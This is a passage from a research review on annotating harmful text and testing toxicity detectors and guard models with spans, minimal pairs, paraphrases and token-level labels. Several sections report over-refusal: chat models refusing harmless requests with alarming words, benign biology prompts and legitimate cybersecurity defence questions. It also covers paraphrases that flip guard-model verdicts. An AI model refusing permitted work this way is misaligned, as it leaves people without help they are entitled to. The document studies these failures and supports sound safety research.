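Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, point out that annotators can agree on a label but highlight different tokens to support it. They report an alpha of 0.49 for the *HateXplain* spans and 0.42 for its labels. For a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about politicians, annotated by two experts, alpha is 0.62 for spans and 0.75 for labels. The two figures of 0.55 for English comments don't mean that raters agreed equally well in both studies, because one is an alpha over sets of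 words and the other is a kappa over characters.

### Toxic comments with no marked words

If every harmful comment contained harmful words, raters should be able to mark some in each comment. The share of comments in which raters could not agree on any words varies widely between datasets.

| Dataset | How the researchers chose the texts | Toxic texts with no agreed span |
|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain* | Posts containing words from hate-speech lists | About 3% |
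| SemEval-2021 | Comments most raters had called toxic | 6% in the training data, 20% in the test data |
| ToxicSpans | Comments at least half of raters had called toxic | 49% |

Schouten and colleagues put the *HateXplain* figure at about 2% of all posts, 41% of which are not toxic. Among toxic posts, the figure is about 3%.

The jump from 6% to 49% is odd, since the competition used 10,629 of the 11,006 comments in ToxicSpans. The few hundred remaining comments cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is a change in the number of raters per comment or in how the researchers combined their marks. In ToxicSpans, three raters read each comment, and a highlighted character counted only if at least two of them had marked it.

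Neither number measures how much toxicity is compositional. A comment can end up without a span because the raters ticked the whole-comment box, marked different words, or no longer thought the comment toxic. Only 51 of the 87 comments in the agreement test seemed toxic to most of the new raters. If that is typical, about 41% of the dataset would have no agreed span for the last reason alone. Some of the remaining cases are clearly compositional. Pavlopoulos and colleagues quote a complaint that people from Portland are moving to California and ruining the culture, in which no particular word is offensive. They also mention sarcastic posts that indirectly call people of some origin inferior.

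The low figures, however, understate compositional harm, mainly because of how the texts were selected. Mathew and colleagues searched for posts with a combined list of hateful and offensive words. Posts that attacked a group without using any of those words could not be included, so annotators who had to justify a label usually had an obvious word to point to. It would be surprising if more than a few percent of the collected posts had lacked a span.

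Civil Comments is a better sample in this respect because human votes, rather than a word list, decided which comments went forward. But subtly offensive comments get fewer votes and are more likely to miss the threshold. The definition of toxicity also excludes whole kinds of harm. The tip to give a six-month-old honey is dangerous, but it would not count as toxic because it is polite and would not drive anyone out of a discussion.

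*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compares English hate-speech datasets and shows how much the selection method can matter. In two Twitter datasets collected using lists of offensive terms, 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contain swear words. The share is 28% in a random sample of posts from Gab and 8% in posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. People may swear less on Stormfront than on Twitter, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. Still, a study that used only the two Twitter datasets would greatly overestimate how often hate speech contains an obviously offensive word.

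### When annotators have to write the harm down

When researchers collect posts whose harm is mostly implied, they generally ask annotators to write down what each post means instead of highlighting part of it.

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners will infer that the speaker thinks women are less qualified. No span contains that insult, and highlighting the whole sentence would not record what is wrong with it. To understand the insult, a reader has to notice the speaker's assumption that hiring more women means lowering standards.

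Sap and colleagues asked crowd-workers about 44,671 posts from sources including offensive joke forums, Twitter and extremist sites. The workers said whether each post was offensive, whether the writer probably meant it to be, and whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote out the stereotype in a short sentence, such as "women are less qualified". They also guessed whether the writer belonged to the group, since a slur can mean something different when members use it among themselves. Pairs of workers gave the same answer on offensiveness 76% of the time (alpha 0.51) and named exactly the same group 80% of the time (alpha 0.50). People can agree on the target of an implied insult about as well as they agree on whether a post is offensive, even when there is no particular word to highlight.

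ElSherief and colleagues went further and tried to remove explicit hate from their data before anyone labelled it. They collected tweets from the accounts of prominent US hate groups, then discarded those that a classifier rated as offensive and any others that contained a word from two lists of swear words and hate terms. Crowd-workers labelled about 19,100 of the remaining tweets and judged 4,909 implicitly hateful and 933 explicitly hateful, about 31% in total.

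This tests fairly directly what a word filter misses, although the proportion applies only to tweets from hate groups. The ratio of implicit to explicit hate also doesn't reflect how often each naturally occurs, because the filtering had removed most of the explicit tweets.

The implicit tweets include "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist", which presents the majority as the real victims of racism. Another tweet expresses mock horror that Disney "will be forced into hiring Americans". According to ElSherief and colleagues, this tweet attacks Disney for supposedly hiring only non-white people when it is read in the context of the hate group that posted it. A reader who didn't know the source could easily take it for an ordinary complaint about outsourcing.

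Sorting these tweets by type, such as irony, threats or stereotypes, was too subtle for crowd-workers, so ElSherief and colleagues hired three research assistants and trained them on seven pilot batches. The assistants' agreement was then a kappa of 0.61 on one check and 0.55 on a later one. After adding more examples of the rarer types, ElSherief and colleagues had two annotators write the target and the implied statement for each of 6,346 tweets.

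### Coded expressions and majority votes

Coded expressions, such as the in-group phrases in *ToxiFrench*, fall between these cases. ElSherief and colleagues note that extremist groups use such language partly so that they can deny what they meant. For readers who know the code, a coded word works like a slur and is easy to highlight, but other readers of the same text see nothing harmful to mark.

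Majority voting discards a coded word if only one of three raters recognises and highlights it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their voting rule may ignore the opinions of minorities, and they publish every rater's spans so that others can combine them differently. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) instead keeps every token that any annotator highlighted. This retains the coded word, but it also keeps every accidental highlight. Salemi and colleagues found one in the competition data, where the marked span in a comment is the meaningless fragment "r one th".

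### The same comment with and without the previous one

If a comment's toxicity depends on the conversation, raters can't mark everything that makes it toxic by highlighting words in the comment. Two studies measured how often context changes toxicity judgments by showing some raters a comment alone and others the same comment with the one it replied to.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, used 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd-workers saw only the comment, while a separate group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

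The effect looks small because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. Raters who saw the context judged only 16 comments toxic, and raters who saw the comments alone missed nine of those. The true share could be quite different, since there were so few cases, but nine out of 16 is more useful than 5.2% to anyone building a filter.

In a larger experiment, the same team had raters judge 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 different ones with it. They labelled 0.6% of the first group toxic and 1.5% of the second. Because the comments differed, the experiment shows a higher overall rate with context but not how many individual labels context would change.

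In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) studied 10,000 posts from Civil Comments. Ten raters had already judged each post without context, and five new raters judged it together with the previous post. The share of raters who found the post toxic changed for 33.9% of posts, but the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. The 33.9% probably overstates the effect of context. One toxic vote out of ten gives a score of 10%, which is impossible with five raters, and two groups of raters would differ somewhat even if both saw the post alone.

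The effect was the opposite of that on Wikipedia. Scores fell for 24.3% of posts when raters saw the context and rose for only 9.6%. "Keep the hell out", for example, sounds hostile until the reader sees that the previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". By contrast, 37% of raters found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic on its own, but 80% did when they saw the post it answered.

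The people marking spans would rarely have been shown a post that was toxic only as a reply, because the toxic posts were selected from Civil Comments using votes from raters who had not seen the previous post.

Both studies also used very little context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the discussion, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The rate of about 5% is therefore little evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation, or harm that depends on a health condition the user mentioned several turns earlier. The rate also depends on the sample. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts were sensitive to context. The 250 posts it ranked highest, out of some two million, included clearly more context-sensitive posts than 250 random ones.

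### Text written by language models

Almost all of this evidence concerns posts that people wrote. The main exception is *ToxiGen* (2022), a set of more than 274,000 statements written by a language model about 13 minority groups. It has similar numbers of toxic and harmless statements for each group, and the toxic ones are meant to be implicitly toxic. In a study of a subset, people took 90.5% of the machine-written examples for human writing. The toxicity labels are less reliable, because they are based on the assumption that a toxic prompt always leads to a toxic statement. Atil and colleagues found the labels particularly noisy and had people re-label a sample.

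The TRuST annotators also marked spans, including in some model-written statements from *ToxiGen*. But these statements imitate remarks that people make about minorities. They don't answer a user's question, and they contain no step-by-step instructions or medical advice.

More recent annotation work has mostly extended the older approach to other languages. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level marks for hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English, and notes that few such datasets exist, even for English. *Training-Time Explainability* uses *HateXplain* and about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. One obstacle is cost. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, marking toxic spans is about three times as expensive as labelling whole posts. Chatbot answers can also be many times longer than comments, and developers who want a label for each token often have another model produce them.

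## What happens when the words or the answer are changed

Annotators' marks show which words readers blame for the harm, but not whether changing those words would remove it. Researchers test this with minimal pairs. The two texts in a contrast pair share nearly all their words, but only one is harmful, as with the honey tips for a six-month-old and a six-year-old. The two texts in a paraphrase pair use different words to say the same thing, so either both are harmful or neither is.

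A word that appears in both texts of a contrast pair is not enough to make a text harmful. A word that appears in only one of two harmful paraphrases is not necessary for the harm. A detector that relies too heavily on words will therefore tend to label both texts of a contrast pair the same way and to label paraphrases differently.

A detector passes a pair only if it classifies both texts correctly. This rule is needed because a detector that labels every text safe never changes its label on a paraphrase, and one that labels every text harmful catches the harmful text in every contrast pair.

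Even a word list can often pass a single contrast pair by including the word that differs. Ruling this out requires a differing word that is harmless elsewhere. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) has 57 such pairs for models that read images. In each pair, the image stays the same and the prompts differ in one word, but only one prompt is unsafe when combined with the image. Every image and every prompt is harmless on its own, so a filter that blocked the differing word would also block harmless prompts about other images.

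### Negation, quotation and reclaimed slurs

Early hate-speech detectors often flagged text just because it named a group, such as "Muslims" or "immigrants". This identity-term bias can arise when a group's name appears mostly in abusive posts in the training data, and the detector learns to treat the name as evidence of abuse.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested for this and similar errors with 3,728 short texts. They chose the types of text partly from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless text is a slightly changed version of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The table shows the share of texts that two commercial detectors, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, classified correctly.

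| Type of text | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral statement that names a group | 84.1% | 100% |
| Harmless: negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: reply that quotes hate to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slur, used by members of the group | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless: swearing that attacks no group | 98.0% | 100% |
| All hateful texts | 89.5% | 9.0% |

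SiftNinja's high scores on negation and quotation mean little, because it missed 91% of the hateful texts. Perspective classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so it wasn't just matching rude words. But it flagged nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement.

Röttger and colleagues also trained two versions of BERT, an older language model, on different hate-speech datasets. One correctly classified 20.6% of the neutral statements about groups, and the other 58.7%. The two versions had the same design, so the training data probably explains much of the difference. *HateCheck* also includes disguised spellings, which work like paraphrases. Perspective caught at least 95% of plainly worded hatred, but only 74% of hateful texts with spaces between the letters of a word.

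Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Perspective and eight language models, four of which were guard models, meaning models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test set was 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and annotated by at least five members of the relevant community. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators was close to chance, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to their prompts. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

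Some of this failure may come from missing information. The annotators had to assume the writer belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard had only the post, and its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots. Most of the systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind the best current models. Still, explaining the distinction to a detector did not always help it draw it. When Chance and Chang told the guard model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because its scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

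### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to chat models, which can make a similar mistake by refusing harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game.

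Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model responds to certain words instead of the whole request. However, full refusals fell from 38% to 14% when they removed Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that told it to be careful. The model's sensitivity to alarming words therefore depended partly on its instructions. A model from Mistral fully refused only two of the 250 safe prompts, but it also fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

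Recent chat models rarely fail this test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six of them each refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. Guard models have also improved. The one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has a false-positive rate of 4% on XSTest.

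These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Röttger and colleagues warn that failing XSTest reveals a weakness but passing it does not prove a general strength. Developers can also train on the test. The training sources listed in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model for prompts, include about 21,000 records from XSTest. The original has 450 prompts, so most of these records are presumably variants or translations. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found almost no relationship between models' rankings on XSTest and their rankings on a newly generated test of over-refusal (a rank correlation of −0.16). Rankings on OR-Bench, a much larger set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, matched those on the new test far better (0.60).

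*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts on the hard part of OR-Bench, and that a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before they reached the model. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and a better chat model would not have fixed that share.

Adding more alarming words to a harmless prompt can also make a false alarm more likely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The Granite guard model's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. A detector that added up word scores would show the same pattern. But the paper's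 own LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms.

Failures are larger when a harmless request keeps the whole vocabulary of a dangerous one. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) took 150 harmful prompts and had a model write a harmless counterpart to each, with the same sensitive words but an educational or defensive purpose. A 7-billion-parameter model with standard safety training refused 98.7% of the harmful prompts and 94.7% of the harmless ones, so it handled at most 5.3% of the pairs correctly. After retraining on similar counterparts, it refused 98% of the harmful prompts but only 32.7% of the harmless ones, so it handled at least 65% of the pairs correctly, although the same method produced both the test pairs and the training examples.

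*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows how training can create this kind of error. In one experiment, the researchers trained every model on the same 256 queries, all harmful, with answers that explained why the request was a problem. For each model, they picked one keyword and added an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose queries contained it. The model came to associate refusal with that keyword. It complied less often with harmless queries containing the word, while its behaviour on other queries stayed largely the same.

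Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84 in *SSP-Bench*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. In *DeShortcut-Align*, false refusals fell by 62 percentage points while refusals of harmful prompts hardly changed, which suggests that this trade-off is partly avoidable.

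### The same meaning in different words

Rewording a request can show whether a model would have reacted differently to another wording, which contrast pairs can't show. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench prompts that chat models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. So a single word can decide whether a model refuses, even when the request stays the same. But most refusals remained after the change, and the models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

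*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured the same weakness in guard models that judge answers. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both sentences are refusals, and the second presumably scored lower only because it contains the word "unsafe".

Pinneri and Louizos then had a language model paraphrase a larger set of answers. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of the answers that the six guard models had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those they had confidently called unsafe, depending on the model.

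The second result is less certain than the first. Few answers probably fell into the "unsafe" group, since the percentages are figures such as 50, 60 and 75. The same small, 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning. It may have softened some hateful statements and missed the change when checking, in which case the guard models' changed verdicts were correct.

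Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the verdicts became very stable, but accuracy fell because the models drifted towards calling everything safe. A more cautious target kept much of the stability and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For two of the guard models, rewording answers into these styles changed more of the confident "safe" verdicts after training than before. In one of them, the share rose from 19% to 27%.

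### One prompt with two answers

A guard model that is meant to check answers can judge the prompt instead. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows that the prompt is a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful. In 41,944 exchanges with seven open-weight models, at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts led any of the models to answer harmfully. On a measure that combines precision and recall, guard models trained on these exchanges scored up to 0.885 out of 1 when they read the answer, but between 0.05 and 0.51 when they read only the prompt.

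Researchers can detect the shortcut by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham (2026), who work at the guard-model company Astroware, did this in *HaloGuard 2.0* with their own streaming detector. HaloGuard 2.0 reads the prompt and the answer, and at each token of the answer estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe.

Lenin and colleagues describe three kinds of false alarm. The detector flagged words used in a harmless sense, such as "kill the lights", "coke" for the drink or "shoot" for photography. It also flagged legitimate answers close to the edge of the policy, such as a defensive explanation of a type of software attack. Finally, it flagged safe answers because of the question. In these cases it reacted at or near the first token, before the answer had any real content, and treated refusals and educational answers the same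 way as harmful ones.

They blame the training data for this last kind. The first training corpus had 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe, and 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. The harmful answers came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply straight away. Few harmful answers therefore had a harmless beginning, so the detector could do well by reacting to the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the corpus also included at least 119,000 safe answers to prompts from its harmful categories.

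Their test has 332 matched pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, an answer that turns harmful partway through, and a safe answer to the same prompt. No prompt in the test appears in the training data. The detector produced these results after the first round of training:

| Which answers the detector flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
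| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The detector probably relied mostly on the prompt and slightly on the answer. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was responding to the prompt, arguing that a detector that used the answers would sometimes flag only the harmless answer in a pair, and this one never did. That argument is doubtful because the detector flagged only one answer in about 46 pairs, and it was the harmful one every time, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the answers had no effect. The timing also suggests that the detector relied on the prompt, since it typically first flagged a harmful answer 40 tokens before the harm began.

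Lenin and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, which gave the detector more safe answers on sensitive topics. The false-positive rate halved, but the detector missed many more harmful answers (recall fell by 17 points), apparently because it had started to treat whole topics as safe.

They then generated 106,043 new answers in which every safe answer had a matching unsafe answer to the same prompt. The matched answers were similar in vocabulary and length, but only the unsafe one gave the user real help in doing harm. About half of the unsafe answers now began harmlessly, for example with a caveat or a general overview.

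A detector can pass the matched-pair test by using any consistent difference between the twins, even one unrelated to harm. In an early version of this corpus, the safe and unsafe twins came from different language models. Training on them raised the detector's score on the matched pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but raised its average F1 on six public benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

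In the final corpus, both twins came from the same language model. Lenin and colleagues retrained a copy of the detector on this corpus and then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. The average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks with the highest share of safe answers, one of which consists of answers to XSTest prompts.

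Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for this released version, so it is unclear how far it still relies on the prompt. In an earlier round, averaging raised the benchmark score but made the retrained copy worse at catching harm that began partway through an answer. The benchmark gain may also be somewhat inflated because they studied the detector's errors on the same six benchmarks when deciding what new answers to generate, although they screened out copies and near-copies of the test answers. The released version still flags 27% of the safe answers in one benchmark, Aegis 2.0, and misses 30% of the harmful answers in another, WildGuardTest.

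### How often these cases occur

Pairs show that neither words nor a prompt is enough to determine harm. They can't show how often this matters in practice, because researchers write or select them to be difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of ordinary use. It tested three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with the toxic prompts removed. The models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them. Some of those refusals were probably justified, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower still. These rates are far below the 94.7% in *DeShortcut-Align*, where every harmless prompt used the vocabulary of a harmful one.

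The error counts depend on labels that are sometimes wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard model's false alarms were reactions to surface wording, but that a notable share involved prompts whose "safe" label was debatable. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their detector and attributed 19.4% to mistakes in the benchmarks' labels.

Averages over ordinary conversations can also hide much higher refusal rates in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology research prompts. The benchmark had only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, and no contrast pairs, so it is hard to tell whether the model reacted to particular words or to the subject as a whole.

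*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real conversations from a competition in which teams defend computer systems, so all the requests were legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of prompts without them. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but people wrote these prompts for different tasks, so the words may not explain the entire gap. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that about 5% of prompts contained such terms and that these prompts made up roughly 13% of the refusals. Most of the mistaken refusals were therefore of prompts that contained none of the words that best predicted refusal.

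## How token labels for model answers are made

Training a streaming detector usually requires a label for every token in an answer. People rarely supply these labels, because answers can run to hundreds of words and, as the Qwen Team reports, annotators agree poorly about individual tokens. Most developers instead take a verdict on a sentence or whole answer, usually from a model, and use a rule to turn it into token labels. It is easy to overlook that these labels are derived. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a streaming detector that needs no token labels, describes two earlier detectors as "token-supervised", although the developers of both derived their token labels from larger units. Each rule relies on a guess about where the harm is, and a detector trained on the labels will tend to reproduce that guess.

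### Marking the content words of harmful sentences

FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers by Li and colleagues, comes closest to giving each word its own label. They started with answers that already had an overall verdict, some from an existing dataset and some from a vote between three moderation tools. They then took three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless.
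2. The researchers keep a harmful answer only if it has at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it has none.
3. Software identifies each word's part of speech. Every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, and every other word as harmless.

In harmful answers to harmful prompts, this labels 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words as harmful. These answers average 416 words, so about 136 words in each are labeled harmful, whereas people marking toxic comments usually chose one or two. The 32.8% follows from the sentence labels and from how common nouns, verbs and adjectives are, so it is not an independent measurement of how much of an answer is harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the rule marks roughly 71% of their words.

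Sentence labels can separate the harmful parts of an answer from the rest, which a single label for the whole answer cannot. For example, one answer in the dataset contains four sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email account and an omelette recipe. The word labels add much less. In the step "Find the victim's email address", the rule would mark "find" and "address" as well as "victim". It can also miss the word that makes a sentence harmful. If "Never give breast milk or formula" refers to a six-month-old, removing "never" would turn it into good advice. The rule marks "give", "milk" and "formula" but not "never", because "never" is an adverb.

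The second step removes much of the evidence about compositional harm. Li and colleagues' harmful answers fell from 14,064 before this step to 12,837 in the final dataset, and their harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245. They describe no other filter, so it seems that about 9% of the harmful answers had no sentence labelled harmful, and 45% of the harmless ones had at least one. Many of these conflicts may be labelling mistakes. But the step would also remove an answer whose harm arises only across several sentences, and could remove one that quotes a dangerous myth and then refutes it. The labelling model's instructions also include only the answer, not the user's question, so it could not label advice to use honey as dangerous if the baby's age appeared only in the question.

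People who judge each word by itself would reject most of FineHarm's labels. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), annotators received a user's request and a single word, and scored from 1 to 3 whether the word itself was a concrete harmful concept. Under their manual, a harmful request does not make a word harmful, so "how", "use" and "step" are not harmful even when the request is about making drugs. By this standard, the dangerous honey tip presumably contains no harmful words. FineHarm's rule labels "give", "six-month-old", "spoonful", "honey" and "cough" all as harmful if the model flags the sentence. Neither set of labels records that the danger comes from giving honey to a baby.

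### Comparing label schemes by their detectors

Li and colleagues had first tried two other ways to label words. In the first, they told a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to make each answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and treated the deleted words as harmful. Some of the worked examples in the instructions made little sense. One shortens "insurance fraud or property theft" to "insurance or property", but another deletes "regardless of" from a harmless sentence about treating people kindly regardless of their beliefs. The labels may therefore have been poor more because of these instructions than because of the deletion method.

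The second method compares two versions of a language model, one with safety training and one without. Both compute a probability for each token of a harmful answer, and a token counts as harmful if the two probabilities differ by a large amount (0.5). This finds where safety training changes what the model would write, which may not be where the harm is. An opening "Sure" could easily be labeled harmful, because the safety-trained model would probably have started a refusal there.

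Li and colleagues inspected the labels by hand and judged neither method reliable, though they give no figures for this inspection. They also trained the same detector on each set of labels. The macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Source of the token labels | Macro F1 | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | 89.92 | 99.2% | 17.4% |
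| Deletion by a language model | 92.76 | 91.0% | 5.6% |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | 97.91 | 98.0% | 2.1% |

The last scheme produced the best detector, but every score in the table is for whole answers, so these results don't show that its token labels are right. The detector flags an answer once a set number of tokens (four in the main experiments) score above a threshold. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues found that their largest detector stopped answers mainly at verbs and nouns. But the labels had marked every verb and noun in a harmful sentence, so this suggests only that the detector learned the labelling rule, not that those words carry the harm.

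If a labelling scheme marked every noun in harmful answers, even those in a harmless passage such as an omelette recipe, and nothing in harmless answers, a detector could learn to recognise harmful answers from context and then flag every noun. It would score very well against these labels even though many of them were wrong. The part-of-speech rule also marks about a third of all words, probably far more than a model that deletes as few words as possible. The detector trained on the rule's labels may have done better partly because it had more tokens labelled harmful to learn from.

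Li and colleagues also found that the detector raised many false alarms when they removed the token labels from training. This is weak evidence that the labels inside harmful answers are good, because it would probably happen even if they were poor. Without token labels, training only requires that at least one token score high if the whole answer does, so nothing pushes the token scores down in harmless answers.

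Benchmark scores for whole answers can also hide a large change in what a detector responds to. For example, early corrective data from Lenin and colleagues greatly improved their detector's results on matched pairs but barely changed its benchmark average.

### Finding the onset by sampling continuations

The Qwen Team looks for a single point in each answer instead of labelling words separately. To train the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, they take an answer that already has the label "unsafe" or "controversial" and search for its onset:

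1. They cut the answer after each token, which gives one prefix per token.
2. Several language models each write continuations of the prefix, and a full-response detector judges the completed answers.
3. The prefix passes the first check if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial, for instance 17 out of 20. The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.
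4. A large language model then judges the prefix by itself, under instructions not to guess what comes next.
5. The first token whose prefix passes both checks is the onset. That token and all later ones get the answer's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The first check estimates the harm forecast. The team added the second because some models continue harmfully almost regardless of the last token, which would make harmless tokens look risky. "To build a bomb, first you must" would probably pass the first check and fail the second, since it contains no instruction yet. The first check can also delay the onset. If an answer states a dangerous myth that most continuations correct, the prefix may not reach 85% until a correction has become unlikely.

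Every token after the onset of harm is labeled unsafe, so an omelette recipe that comes after instructions for breaking into an email account would be labeled unsafe too. This matters little for a streaming detector, which should have stopped the answer by then. But the labels show only where harm starts, not which parts of the answer are harmful.

To test the detector, the team asked annotators to identify the first unsafe sentence in each answer, and dropped answers on which the annotators disagreed. In nearly 86% of the 813 remaining answers without visible reasoning, the detector's first flag fell in the sentence the annotators had chosen. However, Kavumba and colleagues note that the annotators chose the answer's first sentence in 91% of cases. A rule that flagged the first token of every answer would therefore have agreed with the annotators more often than the detector did. Such a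 rule would also flag every harmless answer, but this test included none. The result is weak evidence that the method can find where harm begins when it starts partway through an answer.

Kavumba and colleagues use the same kind of sampling to score each prefix rather than to find an onset. Four models each write four continuations of a prefix, a detector scores the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the training target. If 12 answers score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. Only the last token of the answer gets the answer's actual label. A prefix such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when the original answer was harmful.

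Models differ in how they split text into tokens, so a label attached to the 40th token for one model may fall in the middle of a token for another. Kavumba and colleagues attach each target to a stretch of text, so they can reuse it for a different model. But the target still depends on which models write the continuations. Models that refuse readily make a prefix look safer, and models with little safety training make it look more dangerous. Kavumba and colleagues use four models partly to reduce this dependence. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, they set targets densely near the beginning of longer answers and more sparsely after that.

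### Writing answers with a known onset

Developers don't have to search an answer for the point where the harm starts if they choose that point before the answer is written. Lenin and colleagues did this for about half of the harmful answers in their second training corpus. A model wrote a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately, so the harm starts where the two pieces meet. Tokens before this onset count as safe and the rest as unsafe. Tokens within 16 positions of the onset have three times the usual weight in training, because the detector learns from them when to react.

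Before using this corpus, Lenin and colleagues trained the detector on their first one, which they had labeled less directly. A judge model quoted the first passage that made an answer unsafe, and software then located the quotation in the text. The researchers left an answer out of the training if two judges disagreed about it.

The constructed onsets, described as exact, mark the exact position of the join, but the harm may start a little later because a harmful continuation can open with neutral words such as "The first step is". If the style or subject shifts noticeably between the two pieces, a detector could also learn to react to that shift, much as an earlier version may have learned to recognise the models' writing styles.

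Constructed onsets are also available only for text that developers generate themselves. Lenin and colleagues first trained the multilingual version of the detector on an existing collection of answers in 17 languages, with each answer labelled only as a whole. They labelled every token of the harmful answers as unsafe.

Assuming that all harmful answers follow roughly the same pattern takes less labeling work. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a streaming detector to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and to give the last ten the label of the whole answer. The tokens in between have no labels, but training penalizes the detector if its score changes often or falls after rising. The switch from harmless to harmful can therefore happen anywhere in between, but it should happen at most once.

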